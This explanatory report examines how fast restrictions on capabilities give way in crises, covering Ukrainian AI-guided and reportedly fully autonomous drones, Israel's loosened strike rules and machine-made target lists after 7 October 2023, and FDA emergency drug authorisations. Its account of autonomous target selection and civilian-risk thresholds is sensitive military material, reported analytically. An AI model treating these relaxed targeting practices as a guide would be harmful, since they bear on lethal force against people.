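# How fast held-back AI capabilities are switched on in a crisis

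## What is a held-back capability, and how is its switch-on time measured?

A held-back capability is something that people can already do, or very nearly do, but that a limit keeps out of use. The limit may be a rule, a pledge, a licence condition or a safeguard built into the product. The US military, for example, requires senior officials to approve most weapons that choose their own targets before anyone develops or fields them. Regulators keep medicines off the market until trials have shown they work. Governments forbid companies to ship certain chips abroad without a licence, and AI companies keep some of their strongest models to themselves.

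The switch-on time of a held-back capability is the time from a shock to the first permitted use, with the time to wide use recorded as a separate figure. A shock is a sudden event, such as an invasion, an epidemic, a cyberattack or a rival's launch, that makes the limits on a capability more damaging to keep. How quickly those limits are lifted, and how often they hold, matters to anyone judging how far to trust a promise about AI in an emergency. Most of the evidence comes from older cases in war, medicine and trade, which are comparable only if everyone measures the same thing.

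### Held back or merely unfinished

A capability is held back if approval is all it lacks, meaning that an official or a chief executive could approve its use today and somebody could use it tomorrow. If engineers would still need a year to get it working, the capability is unfinished.

Few real cases pass this test cleanly. *Accelerated therapeutic development during COVID-19* (Katayama and Shikano, 2025) reviews the fourteen COVID-19 treatments that received a US emergency use authorisation (EUA). An EUA permits an unapproved medical product, or a new use of an approved one, during a declared emergency. One of the fourteen was a sedative that the European Union had already approved. Its maker submitted no clinical studies, so it is about as close as medicine gets to a case where only a signature was missing. Eight others were new molecules, and their applications drew on a median of six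 new studies each. Drugs such as baricitinib, an approved arthritis medicine, fell in between. Baricitinib was already being manufactured, but it still had to be tested in COVID patients. "Nearly so" therefore covers a wide range of cases, and it is often more useful to ask how much of the wait a signature would have removed than to sort cases into two groups.

### Who holds the limit

A state sometimes limits its own weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a system before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Two of the officials are the same both times. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*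 (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The scope of the limit is also open to argument because people do not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

In other cases a regulator limits firms, as drug agencies and export licensing offices do. One party then wants the release and another has to approve it, and they have different concerns. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the research group AI Impacts' summary of case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, describes how regulators take the blame when they approve something that goes badly but get little credit when an approval goes well.

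A firm can also set its own limits, which it can change without outside agreement. In May 2025, the AI company Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of written safety commitments, and outside observers thought several of them had become weaker. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), no external body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences.

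A company and a government can disagree over who controls a held-back capability. Anthropic refused to let its Claude models serve autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk. The June 2026 memorandum, as reported in The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, bars an AI company from withdrawing a deployed model from military use on its own. A provision like that moves the decision from the company to the state, so anyone measuring switch-on time first needs to establish whose approval counts.

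### Four ways a limit gives way

An exception permits a named user, product or purpose while the general limit stays in force. Directive 3000.09 contains several. For example, weapons that defend a base or a crewed vessel against sudden or massed attack do not need senior review if they engage only materiel and a human operator supervises them.

A waiver is an exception that a rule provides for, with a named official to grant it. Under the directive, any of four senior officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive both rounds of approval "in cases of urgent military need", and the Deputy Secretary's consent is enough. Usage varies outside the military. *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), a set of recommendations from ACUS, the body that advises US agencies on procedure, uses "waiver" only where Congress expressly gave an agency the power to excuse someone from a rule,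 and "exemption" where that power is only implied.

Some waivers are so large that they differ little from repeal in practice. Barron and Rakoff (2013), in *In Defense of Big Waiver*, use "big waiver" for laws that let an agency undo major provisions Congress itself passed, and they find such waivers at the centre of the No Child Left Behind Act and the Affordable Care Act.

Repeal removes or rewrites the general rule. For example, a US executive order in January 2025 revoked the previous administration's federal AI safety requirements.

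Non-enforcement means that the text of a commitment stays the same, but people stop keeping to it and nobody makes them. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, twenty AI companies promised, among other things, to publish safety frameworks. Eight had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Their failure to publish does not show that any of them released a model it had promised to hold back.

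These routes are not equally easy to date. A repeal usually has a date. A waiver has one too, but the public may never learn it, since even ACUS asks agencies to publish their reasons only as far as practicable. Non-enforcement has no date, so a researcher can only report when somebody first noticed it. ACUS also advises an agency that has granted many similar waivers to consider revising the regulation, so a formal repeal may come long after most of the people who wanted an exception have received one. A researcher who searched only for repeals would then record the limit as durable when exceptions had already removed most of its effect.

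### Four delays

Between the shock and wide use, four things have to happen. Somebody with authority decides that the capability should come into use. Officials or lawyers turn that decision into a valid permission. Engineers adapt the product to the emergency, and its users learn to work with it. Then manufacturers, or whoever supplies the thing, produce enough of it. Total time is the sum:

T = deciding + authorising + adapting + producing

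In an invented example of the arithmetic, a country bans uncrewed cargo boats from its harbours, although one firm already runs two safely on a lake. An earthquake then cuts the coast road.

| Stage (invented case) | Days taken | Day on which it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers decide to let the boats in | 2 | 2 |
| The maritime agency writes and signs an exception for the firm | 12 | 14 |
| The firm refits the design for damaged quays and trains harbour crews | 61 | 75 |
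| Shipyards build enough boats to serve the whole coast | 290 | 365 |

The firm's two existing boats make their first permitted run on day 14, and the coast has a regular service after a year. It would be accurate to say either that the ban was lifted in two days or that the country took a year to use a technology it already had. The decision and paperwork take 14 of the 365 days, about 4%.

The ban may have delayed the country by more than two weeks, because without it the firm might have built a fleet years before the earthquake. In the cases that AI Impacts summarises, limits on deployment also held back development. Building fewer nuclear plants, for example, gave people fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. A limit can therefore lengthen the adapting and producing stages long after it is lifted. With software, a company that already runs a finished model on its own servers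 may need little time to produce it at scale, beyond finding the computing capacity. In that case, deciding and authorising take up most of the total time.

The sum is correct only if each stage counts just the time it adds after the previous one has ended. In practice, people start early. A contractor for the US military's mine-resistant vehicles guessed that troops would want a recovery truck and developed one before the official request. The truck reached the field within six months of official validation. In the formula, a head start like this makes a later stage shorter.

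The truck example comes from GAO's *Urgent Warfighter Needs* (2012), in which the US Congress's auditors measured how long it took to deliver equipment that commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan had urgently requested. Off-the-shelf products took a median of 9.5 months to get through tasking, funding and contracting, and then 4 months to reach troops. Products that still needed technology development took 2 months and 9 months for the same stages, so they arrived sooner overall, after 11 months rather than 13.5. The auditors attribute this to the development projects all building on work already under way, while only three of the eight off-the-shelf purchases did. The ranking is weak evidence because it compares eight off-the-shelf products with only four development projects, three of which answered the same request. No prohibition stood in the way of this equipment either. But the split between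 stages is still informative, because administration took more than two thirds of the time even when the product was finished and soldiers were asking for it.

Nuclear weapons scholars have the closest thing to an established version of this measure. *Nuclear Weapons Latency*, a Texas A&M project, defines latency as the effective time a state without nuclear weapons would need to develop a deliverable one, given its progress so far. *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, raises the question of whether disarmed states could rearm in five days, five weeks, five months or five years. It faults political scientists for often neglecting the technical factors that strongly influence the speed. The *Nuclear Weapons Latency* simulation tool, by contrast, assumes that a government has already decided to build a weapon, so its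 total excludes the time spent deciding, which for a held-back capability would often be the most interesting part.

### When the clock starts

The same case can look fast or slow depending on when the count starts. US regulators authorised the antiviral remdesivir 15 days after its maker applied, and 92 days after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. The gap is larger for the European-approved sedative. By the dates in Katayama and Shikano, its review took 39 days, but authorisation came 407 days after the declaration because the company did not apply until a year into the pandemic.

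A formal request is a convenient starting point because it leaves a dated document, and agencies like to report it. But measuring from the request leaves out whatever happened before it. GAO measured from when the Joint Staff validated a need. By then the request had already passed through the command in the theatre and then US Central Command, so the troops had waited longer than any figure in the audit.

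The count can also begin at the first refusal. Suppose the boat firm had asked for access to the harbours three years before the earthquake and the agency had said no. Permission then took 12 days from the agency's receipt of the emergency request on day 2, 14 days from the earthquake, and three years and two weeks from the first refusal. All three figures are correct, but they have different uses. Counting from the request is fair to the office that handles the paperwork, and counting from the refusal shows how long the limit had withstood ordinary demand. A forecast of what happens after a shock has to count from the shock, though even that date can be a matter of choice. An invasion has a first day, but an epidemic is declared some time after the first patients appear, and a rival's gradual advance may have no clear date at all.

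The end point needs an equally careful definition. Directive 3000.09 counts a weapon as fielded when it becomes available for operational use, and expressly excludes tests, exercises and experiments. Without a similar rule, a well-publicised trial can be mistaken for a switch-on.

### What the record leaves out

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), a survey of technologies that states and companies delayed or abandoned, Matthijs Maas argues that people remember dangerous new weapons and failures of arms control better than projects that were never built. The survey includes Edward Teller's plans for a 10-gigaton bomb, radiological "death dust" weapons, and most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. Maas thinks the list is probably an undercount. Many of its entries would fail the signature test because nobody had finished them, so they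 are better evidence of restraint in general than of limits on working products.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* tries to fill the gap by collecting cases in which someone passed up a valuable technology because it would have harmed others. Its researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, which can show that such cases exist but not how common they are. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that some AI models never leave the company that made them. This makes AI cases harder to count, because outsiders may not know that those models exist.

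The other distortion comes from mistaking technical progress for the relaxation of a limit. Bebtelovimab, an antibody against COVID-19, received its US authorisation 743 days after the emergency declaration, but it was a newly developed product and the regulators' review took only 35 of those days. Recording this as a limit that fell after two years would add a fallen limit to the tally when the limit had caused little of the wait, and would make limits look slower to fall than they are. The opposite error is to mistake a limit for a technical failure. Maas warns that when a state gives up a promising technology out of caution, people later assume that it could never have worked. The best protection against both errors is dated evidence that the capability already worked before the shock, such as trial results, a demonstration or a record of internal use.

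Not every crisis pushes towards release. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. AI Impacts estimates that such trials might have brought COVID vaccines forward by more than a month, yet the first one took place only after several vaccines had been approved by the ordinary route. It is less clear how strong the temptation to lift this limit was, because the lives saved would not obviously have turned into profit for a vaccine maker. Other crises seem to have strengthened limits. Opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima disaster, and much of the public took Chernobyl as a reason to abolish nuclear power, though it could equally have been a reason to design better reactors. AI Impacts is unsure how far such disasters cause the opposition and how far they only supply it with examples. But an accident caused by a technology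 makes the limit on it harder to lift, while an invasion or a rival's launch makes a limit harder to keep, so pooling the two kinds of event would blur any estimate of how long limits last.

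## How fast did war loosen the limits on drone autonomy and machine-aided targeting?

The speed differed greatly between two recent wars. On the day of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli army raised the number of civilians its officers could put at risk in a strike, and by one account it accepted machine-made lists of human targets about two weeks later. Ukraine, which Russia invaded in February 2022, did not start buying AI-guided drones in quantity until 2024, and in mid-2026 it reportedly still forbade drones to pick out and kill people on their own. Much of Ukraine's delay had little to do with permission, because its engineers had to develop most of their systems during the war, while Israel's existed before the attack.

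### What Ukraine handed to the machine

The typical weapon of the war in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers using live video from its camera, often until it crashes into the target and explodes. At first the pilot found and chose the target, then flew the drone all the way to it. This is difficult even without interference. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar's study for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signal delays of two to three seconds and radio links that fail behind hills and buildings.

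The Russian and Ukrainian armies both jam the radio frequencies that drones use, and Russian units place portable jammers around valuable equipment, so pilots tend to lose control just as the drone gets close. Ukrainian jammers disrupt Ukrainian drones too. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who flew with a Ukrainian team in late 2024 and early 2025, called standard FPV drones "highly susceptible" to jamming and came away disillusioned, according to Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026).

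One way to handle lost links was last-mile guidance, software that steers a drone over the final stretch to its target. The pilot selects an object on the screen while the picture is still good, and the drone keeps heading for it even if the link drops. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares the technique to the focus tracking in an ordinary digital camera. The pilot still chooses the target but gives up the steering and, once the link has dropped, the chance to call off the attack if, say, a civilian walks into view.

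Software has also taken over part of the search. CSIS reports that recognition programs on the drone mark likely vehicles and soldiers in the picture at an average distance of 1 km in combat, compared with 300 m for earlier versions. The operator is supposed to confirm the target before the drone attacks, though how much this adds will vary. A speaker quoted by Мартищенко in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (roughly, "Found it, hit it. Now without an operator") says that the operator may not see a target that the AI has already framed from a kilometre away. An operator who approves a target without seeing it is relying mostly on the software.

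With full autonomy, people would decide only where to send the drone, and it would find, choose and attack targets there. That would make it an autonomous weapon system as defined in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

| Step | Who finds the target | Who chooses it | Who steers the last stretch | Position in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted drone | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot | Common from the start of the full-scale war |
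| Last-mile guidance | Pilot | Pilot | Software | Fairly standard on FPV drones by about late 2025 |
| Target recognition | Software and pilot | Pilot | Pilot or software | In use and spreading |
| Full autonomy | Software | Software | Software | One reported test against soldiers, reportedly in 2024 |

Units did not all follow the order in the table. In December 2024, for example, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. People steered all the machines remotely, although the attack looked like a large step towards autonomous war.

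### How much the guidance helped, and how far it spread

Bondar's figures come from dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Her interviewees estimated that around 10 to 20% of strikes reach their target without autonomous navigation, and around 70 to 80% with it. People from several military organisations and companies agreed on these numbers, but some of them sell the equipment, and the numbers don't come from a controlled trial. A successful strike lands within what operators call a reasonable radius, so it will probably hit a tank but not necessarily its weakest point.

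CSIS describes the improvement as three to four times. That fits a rise from 20% to between 70 and 80%, but a rise from 10% would be seven to eight times. Front-line operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap drones succeed 10 to 15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50%. For those pilots, reaching 70 to 80% would multiply the success rate by 1.4 to 2.7. The software is therefore most useful to an army short of skilled pilots, especially as soldiers usually learn to use the autonomous functions in less than a day.

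The study also reports that units now often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This adds little independent evidence, because the hit rates already imply roughly the same numbers. If each drone has the same independent chance *p* of hitting, a unit needs an average of 1/*p* drones for one hit, which is about eight drones at 12% and 1.3 at 75%. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes guidance modules, gave the Kyiv Independent a similar estimate of hit rates rising from 20% to 80%, but this was a preliminary result from one brigade that used his products. Bondar herself told the outlet she suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

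In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones its industry built that year. CSIS calls the purchase a preliminary step and gives no planned share for later years. The percentage probably understates actual use, because manufacturers also sell guidance modules separately. One of them, The Fourth Law, sold its module for $50 to $100, and dozens of drone makers were already fitting it.

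The evidence for wider use since then is mostly descriptive. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*, about the June 2025 raid, cites a finding by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, that neither side was yet deploying AI drones at scale. By January 2026 both armies had drones that sometimes completed the final seconds of an attack on their own, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report. In July, Trench Art described autonomous attack drones "pummeling Russian supply lines". In October, LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("The development can no longer be stopped", 2026) reported that their use was still growing and that jamming might lose its effect.

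After the invasion, the Ukrainian state took roughly two to three years to begin buying AI-guided drones in the thousands, and last-mile guidance took about three and a half to four and a half years to become common. These figures are imprecise partly because "AI drone" can mean anything from simple tracking software to a machine that looks for its own targets. In a November 2026 interview reported in InternetUA's *Військовий пояснив, коли дрони з ШІ стануть масовими на війні* (2026), Yehor Firsov, a serviceman and former member of parliament, still expected the more active use of AI and autonomy to be one or two years away. The article's title implies that AI drones were not yet a mass weapon.

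The clearest percentage for 2026 concerns drones that avoid jamming without autonomy. They trail a fibre-optic cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam and the pilot keeps control until impact. These drones now make up 70% of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). The National Guard is only one branch of Ukraine's forces, but its choice complicates the common argument that jamming must push armies towards autonomy, because the cable met some of the wartime demand for drones that jammers could not stop without handing any decision to a machine.

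### The reported killings near Chasiv Yar

In June 2026 Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, a co-owner of the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Aero Center, said that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier. New Scientist first reported his claim on 10 June in Matthew Sparkes's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026).

Kokhanovskyy's account, retold in dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, is that a Ukrainian unit launched ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. He said they flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which an AI model looked for targets on its own. Nobody could see video from the drones or call them back. Operators then sent piloted drones to inspect the area, and Kokhanovskyy said the ten drones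 had hit "a couple of soldiers and one truck".

Such a test was probably feasible. Azhnyuk, who has no obvious reason to help a competitor, told the Kyiv Independent that full autonomy would already work in one-off demonstrations. It is harder to judge whether this test happened as described. Kokhanovskyy was not there, according to Glavnoe.in.ua's *No operator and no communication*. The drones sent back no pictures, so the account of what they hit depends on a later inspection of a battlefield where other weapons could have caused the same damage. Kokhanovskyy also wants Ukraine to change its rules, and he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that needs a human only at the last step. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports both facts, but its statement that he "confirmed" the killings is too strong for a claim with one source.

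Kyiv has not confirmed the test. In *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Gerald Mako considers confirmation unlikely because Ukraine's official position is that it fields no systems that select and engage targets without human involvement. The date is also slightly uncertain. "Two years ago" points to mid-2024, but Glavnoe.in.ua places the test during counteroffensive operations. Ukraine's large counteroffensive around Bakhmut took place in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russia was the side attacking Chasiv Yar. The term "counteroffensive" may refer to a local counterattack.

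If mid-2024 is right, the test came about 28 months after the invasion, and the public heard of it about two years later. A list of broken limits compiled in 2025 would therefore have included no autonomous killing in Ukraine. It is still unclear whether to count the event. Directive 3000.09's definition of fielding excludes tests, but this single test was on live soldiers. The simplest solution is to record it separately, as an unconfirmed first use with no sign of wide use afterward.

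### Which uses the Ukrainian ban covers

Mako writes that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI during "the final stage of target interception". Taken literally, this would ban last-mile guidance, which uses AI in the final stage of an attack and is being bought by the Ukrainian military. Other accounts describe a narrower rule. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* calls it a ban on "fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans", and dev.ua, also retelling the New Scientist report, says it concerns enemy personnel.

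The narrower version removes most of the conflict. The rule seems to forbid software from selecting a human target itself. With last-mile guidance, a pilot may select a soldier on the screen, and the software then pursues that soldier. Machines may have more freedom against equipment. The site dev.ua mentions 2023 reports of Ukrainian drones that found and attacked vehicles without human help, and also reports that Ukrainian interceptors have begun to shoot down Russia's Shahed attack drones autonomously. But a truck usually has a driver, so the line between people and equipment is less clear than it sounds.

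None of these accounts quotes the text of the ban or says when it began. CSIS found no formal definition of "autonomy" or "autonomous weapons system" in Ukrainian law or policy, so the ban may be an order, a procurement condition or just a shared understanding with manufacturers. It is therefore unclear whether the reported test broke the ban, was exempt from it or predated it.

The reasons for requiring human confirmation seem to be as much practical as moral. An interviewee in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* describes it as a safety measure more than an ethical one, and recounts a case in which recognition software classed a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian. Nobody died, but according to the interviewee, the mistake persuaded the people involved that they could not delegate such decisions. This kind of limit may weaken as the software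 improves, because its supporters do not object to autonomy itself.

There is already pressure to relax the rules. Tom's Hardware reports that officials were discussing looser ones with defence companies in June 2026. The same month, Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, said that Ukraine keeps a human in the loop for combat decisions but that AI could eventually outpace people, who would then slow those decisions down. He also asked how people could keep up, Hunder reports in *Ukraine's Defense AI Chief Predicts 'New Paradigm' of Warfare*. President Zelensky has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to Kakissis (2026) in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*. A binding international treaty on autonomous weapons looks distant. InternetUA reports that talks in Geneva on a mandate to negotiate one ended without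 result in November 2026 because Russia objected.

No source reports that Ukraine has lifted the ban. The case is therefore censored, meaning that the limit was still in place when observation ended and only its minimum duration is known. Even that minimum is uncertain because nobody has published the ban's starting date. But the ban was reportedly still in force in June 2026, more than four years into a war for national survival against a larger army. A simple theory of wartime pressure would predict an end to the ban by then.

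### Was permission the obstacle in Ukraine?

Last-mile guidance was held back mostly by technology rather than by legal limits. Bondar concludes that full autonomy was missing from the battlefield primarily because the technology, AI in particular, was not ready, and Ukraine had no legal definition of autonomy to relax. Developers had to make tracking software run on a cheap computer small enough for an FPV drone, keep it locked on to a vehicle driving through shadow, and retrain it when the enemy changed its camouflage. Of the four delays, adapting and producing took up most of the time.

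The nearest thing to a loosened limit was Ukraine's faster approval of equipment for military service. Ukraine approved 140 drone designs in the first nine months of 2024, out of just over 200 introduced since the invasion. It also began to approve guidance modules as separate components so that the military could buy them in bulk. Faster approval presumably shortened the wait for AI-guided drones, but it also did so for drones without AI.

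The evidence that rules held back full autonomy against people is more mixed. Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that his project had gone no further because of the existing restrictions. If he is right, a working capability has lacked only official permission since 2024. But Azhnyuk said that while one-off demonstrations were possible, massive deployment was nowhere in sight. Andriy Chulyk of Sine Engineering, another maker of drone guidance, said that his company was not pursuing full autonomy. He noted that Tesla had spent ten years and enormous sums on self-driving cars without producing one that people could fully trust.

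Ukrainian drones mostly carry cheap analogue cameras. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that software using their images can distinguish a tank from a person, but cannot reliably distinguish a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. Kokhanovskyy's test avoided this problem by using an area where the unit was willing to kill everything the drones found. That might work on a part of the front where only enemy troops are present, at least until the line moves or someone tries to surrender. It would not work for long-range drones, which fly over Russian towns, and the Kyiv Independent sees no chance that Ukraine will let those choose their own targets soon.

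So a signature would probably allow a narrow use now, but wide use would still need better cameras and software. Tsvok, whose job gives him a good view of both the rules and the technology, told AP (2026) in April that full integration of AI across the battlefield might be several years away.

### Israel after 7 October 2023

Israel is a much better test of how fast rules can change, because its army already had a machine-aided targeting system. The Gospel, which proposes buildings and other sites to bomb, was in use during the fighting of May 2021. *'A mass assassination factory'*, Yuval Abraham's 2023 investigation for the magazine +972, quotes Aviv Kochavi, the chief of staff during that fighting, as later saying that the system produced 100 targets in a day, whereas the army had previously produced 50 in Gaza in a year. The restraint on bombing before the war was a set of rules about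 how many civilians a strike could endanger, who could approve it and how carefully officers had to check the target.

The first of these rules changed within hours of the Hamas attack, which began at about half past six in the morning on 7 October. At 1 p.m. Israel's military leadership issued an order that let mid-ranking officers strike thousands of militants and sites that had not been a priority in earlier wars, and risk the lives of up to 20 civilians in each strike. Kingsley, Odenheimer, Shbair and colleagues (2024) revealed the order in the New York Times article *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials and reviewing dozens of military records. They found that in earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. Officers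 could sometimes risk the lives of up to five civilians, and the limit rarely rose to ten or more.

An order of 8 October allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, and the army dropped that cap two days later. On a few occasions commanders approved attacks on Hamas leaders that put more than 100 civilians at risk. The army also used up much of its pre-war list of vetted targets within days, and it needed new ones faster than human analysts could produce them.

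Software filled part of that gap. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), a second investigation for +972, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. At its peak, the system marked as many as 37,000 people. The officers said that about two weeks into the war, the army approved the automatic adoption of Lavender's lists. Staff had first checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that the system was right about a person's links to Hamas in 90% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked.

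Before the war, the army named only senior figures as targets for assassination, and an officer had to go through a long process of cross-checking evidence to name one. After Lavender was approved, one of Abraham's sources described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure the target was a man. According to +972, the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths when targeting a junior militant. The Times interviewed a different, larger group and reported nearly the same number, which makes that part of the account more credible. The two-week date for Lavender's approval depends much more on Abraham's six anonymous officers.

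The army disputes his description. It told +972 that it uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, that its information systems are merely tools for analysts, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. It acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said its forces had continued to use lawful means and methods in a conflict without precedent.

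The denial and the officers' testimony are partly compatible, because a directive can require an independent examination while the people carrying it out spend 20 seconds on it. Such non-enforcement would explain why the change to the civilian-harm threshold can be dated to an exact hour, but the change in how names were checked only to an approximate week. The remaining disagreement is over whether commanders formally approved the shortcut, as Abraham's sources say.

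The Israeli case also shows the difference between limits on civilian harm and limits on the use of AI, which discussions of AI in war often conflate. An army could raise the number of civilians an officer may endanger without using any AI. But the higher threshold made many more people eligible as targets, including ordinary militants at home with their families, and the army would have struggled to find them so quickly without Lavender or a similar system. The Times found that the army began to tighten its rules in November 2023, and halved the number of civilians that officers could endanger when they attacked low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat. The rules remained far looser than before the war.

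## How fast do regulators release unapproved medicines in an emergency?

On several occasions, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has issued an emergency use authorisation on the day the government declared the emergency. But ten of the fourteen COVID-19 treatments that Katayama and Shikano examined took more than a year to get one. Preparing and running trials took most of that time. These delays are easier to measure than those in war, because the FDA follows a published procedure that produces a dated document at most steps.

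### From determination to revocation

The agency's own guide, FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization*, and a legal study, *Assessing COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* by Parasidis, Berman and Zettler, describe the procedure:

1. The secretary of health, homeland security or defence determines that there is an emergency or a significant potential for one.
2. The health secretary declares that the situation justifies emergency authorisations for a class of product, such as tests or drugs.
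3. A company or government agency requests an authorisation for a particular product.
4. The FDA reviews the evidence.
5. If it agrees, the FDA issues a letter that names the permitted use and can set conditions, for instance on who may give or receive the product.
6. The FDA reviews the authorisation periodically and can revise or revoke it. Any authorisation still in force lapses when the health secretary's declaration ends, which for COVID-19 drugs will be in June 2027, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *Termination of Declaration Authorizing Emergency Use of Drug and Biological Products* (2026).

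The FDA can authorize an unapproved medicine in an emergency only if the disease is serious or life-threatening and there is no adequate, approved and available alternative. It must also find it reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. Ordinary approval has a much higher standard, requiring "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The FDA can refuse a product even if it meets all the emergency criteria.

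An emergency use authorization (EUA) is a form of waiver, and the law sets no deadline for its review. In normal times, the FDA aims to finish a standard review in ten months and a priority review in six, each after a 60-day filing period (Ghadanian and Schafheutle, 2023, *Comparison between European Medicines Agency and US Food and Drug Administration*). The agency has said it is prepared to act on an EUA within hours or days.

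Congress created the procedure in July 2004 through the Project BioShield Act, after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001. According to FDLI's *FDA Emergency Use Authorization*, a history of the power, Congress was mainly concerned with bioterrorism and much less with natural epidemics. It also had a more immediate reason, a lawsuit over the military's anthrax vaccine. The US military had required its personnel to be vaccinated from 1998 because it feared an attack with airborne spores, but the FDA had approved the vaccine only against anthrax caught through the skin. Six service members sued in 2003, and a federal court halted the programme because the Pentagon had obtained neither their consent nor a presidential waiver of it.

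The first EUA, in 2005, covered this same vaccine and allowed the programme to resume. Congress had created a way around a limit that a court had just enforced. A second law, passed the same year, protects the makers of emergency products from almost all lawsuits, which removed one reason for companies to hold a product back. The FDA used its new power sparingly at first, issuing 22 EUAs during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, but it issued more than 400 in the first thirteen months of COVID-19.

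### Where the time went for COVID-19 treatments

Katayama and Shikano count from 30 January 2020, when the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency, and divide the time to authorisation into three periods. Start-up lasts until the first new trial that the company later submitted is registered. The trial period then lasts until the company applies for an emergency use authorisation (EUA), and review lasts until the FDA authorises the product.

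Across the fourteen treatments, start-up took from 7 to 383 days, trials from 0 to 909 and review from 15 to 271. The total ranged from 92 to 1,154 days. The periods for individual products follow from the dates in the study:

| Treatment | Start-up (days) | Trials (days) | Review (days) | Total (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remdesivir, an antiviral already tested against Ebola | 7 | 70 | 15 | 92 |
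| Bamlanivimab, a new antibody | 120 | 130 | 34 | 284 |
| Nirmatrelvir/ritonavir (Paxlovid), a new antiviral | 383 | 247 | 62 | 692 |
| Vilobelimab, an antibody already in trials for a skin disease | 64 | 909 | 181 | 1,154 |

Remdesivir was the fastest of the fourteen. Its maker, Gilead, already had safety data from earlier studies, and three large trials in COVID patients, one led by the US government, began at almost the same time. Gilead applied on 16 April and the FDA authorised the drug on 1 May. Trials took 76% of the 92 days and review took 16%. If the FDA had authorised the drug on the day Gilead applied, the authorisation would have come on day 77.

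The health secretary's declaration did not delay remdesivir either. It took effect for drugs on 27 March, eight weeks after the WHO's declaration, and Gilead did not apply until 20 days later. Across all fourteen products, review took between 5% and 27% of the total time, or about 14% when the products are pooled.

The 14% figure understates regulation's share of the delay, since companies ran the trials largely because the FDA requires evidence. A regulator willing to rely on the Ebola studies could have released remdesivir much sooner. But nobody knew in January 2020 whether the drug helped COVID patients. Finding out took most of the 70 days, and approval alone could not have answered that question.

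The emergency did make the trials much faster. A new drug normally takes about nine years to get from its first clinical study to approval. During the pandemic, companies overlapped trial phases that they would usually run one after another, and many applied using interim results. The maker of bamlanivimab, for example, started its first safety study and a much larger trial at almost the same time. The FDA accepted less evidence than usual, and accepted it earlier, but the evidence was mostly of the usual kind. Every product except the European-approved sedative had been tested in a placebo-controlled trial.

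Regulators did not always authorise existing drugs quickly. Tocilizumab, an approved arthritis medicine, was the second of the fourteen to start COVID trials, but the trials gave inconsistent results and authorisation took 511 days. Anakinra, also an arthritis drug, had the longest review, at 271 days, perhaps because its maker sought European approval first.

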